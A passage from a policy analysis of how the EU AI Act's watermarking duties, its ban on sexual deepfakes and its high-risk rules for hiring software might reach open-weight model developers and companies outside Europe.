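Every copy of the file contains the altered decoder, but in 2024 other researchers removed the mark by fine-tuning the model, with little loss of picture quality. A developer that relies on such a mark can expect it in pictures made with the published model, including those made by many people who have never heard of Article 50, but not necessarily in pictures made with modified versions.

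Text is even harder to mark. One common method makes the model slightly favour certain words, and a detector counts how often they appear. The software that picks each word usually adds the mark, so a person running the model locally controls the marking. InfoQ (2026) reports that such marks are much weaker after translation or repeated paraphrasing, and in texts of fewer than 60 tokens. Computer code can trigger false alarms because it offers little choice of words.

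### The marking code and the developers missing from it

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking in June 2026, separate from its code for general-purpose models. An earlier draft called for developers of generative models to implement marking themselves, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported that the March draft eased model developers' duties, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the final model-level marking requirements as softened. The drafters therefore weakened the part of the code that could have led to marking being built into model weights and reaching users abroad with them.

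The final code generally requires two layers of marking, such as a signed record and a watermark. Paul, Weiss explains that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard. Only text longer than 200 tokens needs a watermark. Providers must also offer a way to check whether their system made a given item, usually for free. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detection service, so that a newspaper doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

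A hosted service can meet these requirements on its own servers. A small team that publishes a complete open-source generator would have to find a way to sign records on other people's computers. It would also have to pay for a detector, though it may earn nothing from the program. Freshfields notes that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use of a costly detector, but journalists, researchers and the authorities keep free access.

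About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 by 18 November. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for businesses that use AI to make content had 219, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Many of the others are small consultancies and software firms, so the total is a poor guide to the share of AI-generated pictures that the code covers.

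Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek are not on the list. Huxiu noted in August that no Chinese model developers were listed and that the only Chinese company the Commission had named was Lenovo, which mainly makes computers. It argues that Chinese developers are caught between European and Chinese authorities, because if they promote open weights in Europe and sign European codes, Beijing may move faster to restrict exports of their best models. This is speculative, and it cannot explain why Stability AI, Midjourney and xAI, which are not Chinese, are also missing.

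A developer that hasn't signed still has to comply if it provides a system in the EU. It must show that its own measures are good enough, and the European Commission says different national authorities will assess this case by case. Some of those authorities may not be ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had reported setting up a contact point for this supervision, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

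### A hosted generator and an open one

OpenAI attaches signed records to its output and adds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google. The company reports that it has extended these marks to audio and plans to cover text. It mentions no separate version for Europe.

OpenAI would gain little by making one. A picture generated in São Paulo can appear in a Lisbon newspaper an hour later, and 高 notes that the Act also covers foreign providers when organisations in the EU use their output. OpenAI cannot know in advance which pictures will end up in the EU. An invisible mark also drives away few customers elsewhere, so d in the earlier cost comparison is close to zero, and marking everything is better than paying to sort pictures by destination.

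That makes marking by hosted services a good candidate for a de facto Brussels Effect, but EU law is only one possible cause. OpenAI began adding signed records to pictures in 2024, more than two years before the duty took effect. California passed a marking law, also in 2024, and China has required hidden marks in AI-generated files since September 2025. EU law may have had more influence on companies that were slower to start marking. In the year before the code, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found that only a minority of widely used image generators marked their pictures adequately.

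Black Forest Labs, the German developer of the FLUX image models, has signed the provider section of the code. It runs some models as a hosted service and offers others as downloadable weights. It can mark every picture its service makes, for customers in any country. But when the designer in Jakarta downloads FLUX weights and runs them in software of her choice, she decides whether to keep any mark the software adds. The code no longer requires a mark inside the weights, so the company's signature does not guarantee her one.

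HunyuanImage 3.0 is further from the EU's reach, because Tencent has not signed the code and its licence for the model excludes the EU. A company that ignored the licence and built a European app on the model would have to mark the images itself.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission had not proposed this ban. The Council added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, while Parliament proposed a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) accepted that the harm was real but called the ban rushed, because the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge its results.

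The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. It excludes cartoons, and edits that do not make an existing picture more revealing or explicit. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. That provision allows authorised testing where national law permits, so a developer can check whether its safeguards work.

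A system made for either purpose may not be sold or given away in the EU. General tools are harder to judge because almost any capable image generator could be misused. The law bans a general tool only if users can produce such material predictably and repeatedly "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has failed to take reasonable and adequate precautions. The preamble lists possible precautions, but only some of them carry over to a downloaded copy.

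| Precaution | Where it works | What reaches a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | In the weights | The full effect, until someone trains the missing material back in |
| Training the model to refuse | In the weights | The full effect, until someone trains the refusals away |
| Filtering requests and finished pictures | In the surrounding software | Only what the user keeps switched on |
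| Detecting abuse and acting on complaints | At the company running the service | Nothing |

The outcome for open weights depends on what counts as a significant technical modification, which the law does not define. If users can disable a generator's filter by changing a setting, an authority could easily find that change insignificant, and the filter alone would then not be an adequate precaution. If users would have to collect pictures and retrain the model, the developer has a much better defence. Ready-made modifications complicate the question, because a change that took one person a week of skilled work to make may take others only a minute to install.

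A strict reading of the ban would push developers to remove sexual pictures from their training data, and that would protect people in every country. If the developer of FLUX or Hunyuan did this to satisfy Europe, a woman in Jakarta would be safer from a neighbour who has the model. The developer might still train a less restricted version for other countries if enough users wanted one, for instance to make lawful nude art.

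Developers also have some ways around the strict reading. The ban applies to systems, so a developer could argue that it published only a model. The European Union seems to have expected the ban to cover some open releases, because the preamble mentions them when explaining what a provider must do after learning of misuse. But under the preamble, the provider only has to make corrections that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. For an open-weight developer, that may mean little more than publishing a better version.

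The law puts little pressure on ordinary business users to choose a safer model. An advertising agency in Lyon may make lawful pictures with a generator that has inadequate safeguards, even though the provider should not have released it in that state. The agency would break the law if it used any generator to make the prohibited material. A person who does so privately falls outside the Act's definition of a user, though criminal law may apply.

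The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for start-ups and other small firms. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could therefore pay at most €70,000. Read literally, the rule sets a limit of zero for a start-up with no turnover, and many teams that give models away have none. The authorities could still order such a team to withdraw its system.

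Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that bans would have little effect abroad. This fits apps made only to undress people in photographs, because the apps' owners can block European visitors. It fits general tools less well, because for them the ban works more like a safety standard. A hosted service would also struggle to explain to customers in Brazil why it protected only Europeans from sexual deepfakes.

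### Hosts and app stores

The ban applies to whoever first places a system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Sites that host other people's models do none of these merely by storing a file, so they are not the main target. However, authorities can order a website to remove an offer under the EU's general rules on product safety, which also cover AI systems, when nothing else would end a serious risk. The Digital Services Act also requires hosting sites to act on illegal content they know about.

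An app store can remove an app made for undressing people in photos soon after a complaint, because the app's description usually makes its purpose obvious. A site that hosts open models has a harder decision, because someone may have trained a file described as a portrait model to produce sexual pictures of one actress, and the site might have to run the model to find out.

An app can disappear from stores in one country and stay available in others, as DeepSeek's did when it disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. Model hosts usually offer everyone the same page, so they may find it simpler to delete a file worldwide, especially if it also breaks their own rules.

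### Whether hosted tools are enough

Running a large image model at home takes a powerful graphics card and some patience, so most people probably use a hosted generator, which they can do from a phone. If so, Article 50 could lead to marks on most AI-generated pictures even if no open-weight developers changed their models. Nobody can measure the exact share, because nobody can count the pictures made on private computers.

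The argument is strong for everyday pictures. A teacher who uses a detector to check whether a pupil drew a poster will often get a correct answer. The argument is weaker for deliberate deception, because people who want to deceive have a reason to choose tools that don't mark their images.

Suppose that hosted services make 950,000 of a million AI-generated pictures and mark them all, and that one in 10,000 of these is meant to deceive. The other 50,000 are made locally without marks, and one in 100 of these is meant to deceive. That gives 95 deceptive pictures with marks and 500 without. In this invented example, marks cover 95 per cent of all the pictures but only 16 per cent of the deceptive ones. A newspaper that treated a missing mark as proof that a photograph was real would be wrong about the other 84 per cent of deceptive pictures.

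The same reasoning applies to sexual deepfakes. If hosted services refuse to make them, casual users may give up, which would spare many victims. The most determined users would move to local models, where only safeguards built into the weights could hinder them.

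## Applications built on open weights and sold in Europe

Many people use AI models through products, such as a bank's chatbot or an employer's software for sorting job applications. The company that sells the product may have customers in Europe even if the model's developer has none. EU rules that don't spread through the developer might therefore still spread through the companies that build on its weights.

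### Which foreign companies the Act covers

Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the AI Act covers a company outside the EU in two main situations: when the company supplies an AI system in the EU, and when someone in the EU uses its system's output. This applies regardless of whose model the system is built on.

Suppose a company in Bengaluru downloads a Qwen model, fine-tunes it, and builds software that ranks job applicants. When it sells the software to an employer in Munich, it becomes the provider of an AI system on the EU market. Alibaba remains responsible for Qwen as a model. (If Qwen's licence had clearly excluded Europe, the Bengaluru company would have become the model's provider too.)

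The company might instead sell the software only to a recruitment agency in Mumbai, which ranks applicants for the Munich employer and emails back a shortlist. The Act still applies, because the employer uses the output in the EU. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* explains that legislators added this rule partly to stop European companies from avoiding the Act by sending their data abroad for processing.

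It is unclear how far the rule extends. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 refers to output that "is used" there. If an applicant in Mumbai forwarded her score to a recruiter in Lisbon, only Article 2's wording would cover that use. The Commission wrote in its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough to trigger them. But Slaughter and May note that, according to other Commission guidance, a company may not be able to rely on its terms of use alone to keep a system out of Europe.

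Releasing the software as open source would not exempt the Bengaluru company either, because the open-source exemption for AI systems does not cover high-risk ones. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concluded that this exemption has little practical effect, since most of the Act's duties apply to the systems it excludes.

### What the company would have to do

The Act imposes no extra duties for most AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. But software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and its provider has many extra duties.

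| Duty | What it means for the Bengaluru company |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Find ways the software could harm applicants, and reduce them |
| Data quality | Check that the data suits the applicants it will rank, and look for bias |
| Documentation | Describe how the software works, for the authorities and for employers |
| Records | Make the software log its own operation automatically |
| Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, question and override a ranking |
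| Accuracy and security | Test the software, state how accurate it is, and protect it from tampering |
| Conformity assessment | Check the software against the rules before selling it |
| Monitoring | Keep checking how the software performs after the sale |
| EU representative | Appoint someone in the EU to deal with the authorities |

Using a downloaded model makes some of this harder. The company never saw the text that Alibaba trained Qwen on, and open-source developers do not have to give technical information to the companies that build on their models. Slaughter and May describe a similar problem for users who become the provider of a high-risk system by modifying it, because many of a provider's duties depend on knowledge or control that these users may not have. The Bengaluru company can still test the finished product, for example by submitting the same CV under a man's name and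 a woman's name and comparing the rankings.

A company probably cannot avoid the high-risk category by dividing the ranking between two programs, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat AI systems that work together as a single system for this purpose.

### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules might spread beyond the EU through hiring software, while Engler expected its makers to follow few of those rules outside Europe. Either could be right about a particular duty, because some duties cost far more than others to apply abroad.

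The software company would probably keep logs everywhere, as Engler suggested, because storing them costs almost nothing. If an employer in Mumbai receives 10,000 applications a month and the software logs 10 kilobytes about each, the total is 100 megabytes a month. Some employers might still ask for a way to turn logging off, because a rejected applicant could use the logs as evidence in court.

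Human oversight costs the software company little, but its customers need staff to carry it out. The company can give every customer the same screen, with the reasons for each ranking and a button to override it. If a recruiter spent two minutes checking each of the 10,000 rankings, the work would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. The Act does not require a person to check every ranking, but the Munich employer must assign suitable staff to oversee the software. The Mumbai employer has no such duty under EU law, and if it accepts every ranking unread, its applicants will gain very little from the override button.

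The spread of the Act's data-quality rules is harder to predict. If the company removed biased hiring decisions from its fine-tuning data and gave everyone the resulting model, applicants in Mumbai would benefit too. But the Act requires data that suits the place where people will use the system, and German applications cannot show whether the software marks down Indian applicants whose surnames suggest a lower caste. The company could check this with Indian applications, but the Act would not require it to. The company could also fine-tune a separate model for India at little cost.

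Accuracy tests have the same limitation, since a good result on German applications proves little about Indian ones. But they can uncover faults that affect everyone. If a test showed that the software ignored the second page of every CV, the company would have no reason to leave the fault in the Indian version. Customers may find faults too. The European Union's July amendments allowed employers that use high-risk systems, not just the systems' providers, to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect bias. If the Munich employer found that the software disadvantaged an ethnic minority, the company could correct the model for all its customers.

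The company would probably take the formal steps, such as appointing a representative, only in Europe. It might advertise its compliance elsewhere, but Slaughter and May report that many companies doubt that describing their product as "high-risk" will help sell it.

Companies that host very large models have a stronger reason to keep a single version. Slaughter and May's most significant example of a provider adjusting worldwide is Anthropic, which decided to build text watermarking into its models for all users and linked the decision to the AI Act. The firm adds that the decision may have had more to do with computing costs, because running different models in different regions takes a lot of computing power. The Bengaluru company has less of this problem. Its model may be small, and it may already run separate copies for employers that want to keep applicants' data in their own country.

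### A company with no European customers

Suppose a competitor in Chicago downloads the same Qwen model and sells ranking software only to American employers, who use it only for jobs in the United States. The AI Act does not apply to this company, so EU law does not require it to check its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight or test for accuracy.

The weights would not carry these protections either. The EU's duties on hiring software apply to the finished product, so they give Alibaba no reason to test whether Qwen ranks job applicants fairly. If the Chicago company does check for bias, American law is more likely to be the reason. New York has rules on AI in recruitment. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, reports that Colorado has a law requiring safeguards against discrimination when companies use AI in areas such as employment.

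If one of the company's customers, an American employer, opened an office in Lyon and wanted to use the same software there, the company would have to comply with the Act or turn down the business. If it complied, it would have to choose whether to maintain one version of the software or two, as its competitor in Bengaluru does.

Until then it can charge less, because it has no European compliance costs to recover. Open weights probably make such companies more common, since a start-up can build a product without renting a model from a developer that wants to keep its European customers.

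### Why nobody can check these predictions yet

The high-risk duties have not started. According to The National Law Review, the July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies needed to apply the rules.

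Until December 2027, the Bengaluru company can sell its software in Munich without meeting these duties, although privacy and discrimination law already apply. If it keeps no logs in Mumbai today, that isn't evidence against the Brussels Effect, because the Act does not yet require logs in Munich either. Evidence from medical devices, where Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules were most likely to spread, will be among the last to arrive.

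### What almost 3,000 companies disclosed

The broadest data so far comes from companies' own public documents. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, worked with UNESCO to collect documents such as annual reports and web pages on responsible AI from 2,972 companies around the world. They used a language model to answer a standard set of questions about each company, and told it to record an answer only where a document contained explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

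The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 13 per cent of the companies claimed to follow a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53 per cent cited the EU AI Act, compared with 12 per cent for the American government's voluntary framework and 10 per cent for the international ISO/IEC standards. Nearly half of the companies citing the Act operated outside the EU. According to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article about the Foundation's analysis, more of them came from the United States than from any other non-EU country.

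These percentages amount to roughly 200 companies citing the Act, about 100 of them from outside the EU. That is only about 3 per cent of the whole sample. The sample is also mostly large companies, so it provides little evidence about small firms that build products on downloaded models.

Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) described nearly half the companies citing the Act as having no legal obligation to follow it. But being headquartered outside the EU does not exempt a company. An American company that sells AI products in Germany has to follow the Act there, and it may cite the Act for that reason alone. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO themselves note that the Act covers many companies outside the EU, and they take its popularity as a sign that companies are more likely to adopt a framework when the law requires it. Many of the citations would then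 be evidence of what Greenleaf calls extraterritorial application, rather than of a de facto effect.

A company can mention the Act without changing anything, even if it has no duties under it. The writer in The Brussels Times, who is more hopeful about the Act's reach, accepts that "influence is not the same as impact". The figures are for 2025, before the high-risk duties applied, so a company that cited the Act then may have been describing a plan. Across the whole sample, 43.7 per cent of companies reported having an AI strategy, but only 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems, and 2.7 per cent reported keeping a formal register of their AI models. Companies may do more than they disclose, so these figures do not measure conduct either.

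No study appears to have measured conduct directly. A researcher could do so by comparing the same hiring software in Munich and Mumbai before and after December 2027, to see whether it keeps logs by default and how often recruiters override it. The researcher would need help from the software company or its customers, because outsiders rarely see how an employer has set up such software.

### Siemens and Qwen

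Siemens has not confirmed reports that it has built Qwen into its industrial software, nor has it said that it sells anything built on Qwen in Europe. In a statement from Beijing in March 2026, Siemens wrote that its partnership with Alibaba "explores" how Qwen could support AI functions in its product lifecycle management software, which engineers use to manage a product from design onwards. The firmer part of the agreement, which offers engineering simulations on Alibaba's cloud, is for customers in China. Caixin's *Siemens Unveils 26 China-Made Products in Industrial AI Push* (2026) also described the products launched at the event as tailored for the Chinese market.

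If it did, the high-risk duties would probably not apply to an assistant that helps engineers with their designs. AI can be high-risk when it serves as a safety component of a regulated product, but the European Union clarified in its July amendments that AI that only assists users or improves performance does not count as one.

Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, is better documented. But a programming tool is unlikely to be high-risk either, so programmers in Europe would probably see no change in it when the high-risk duties begin.
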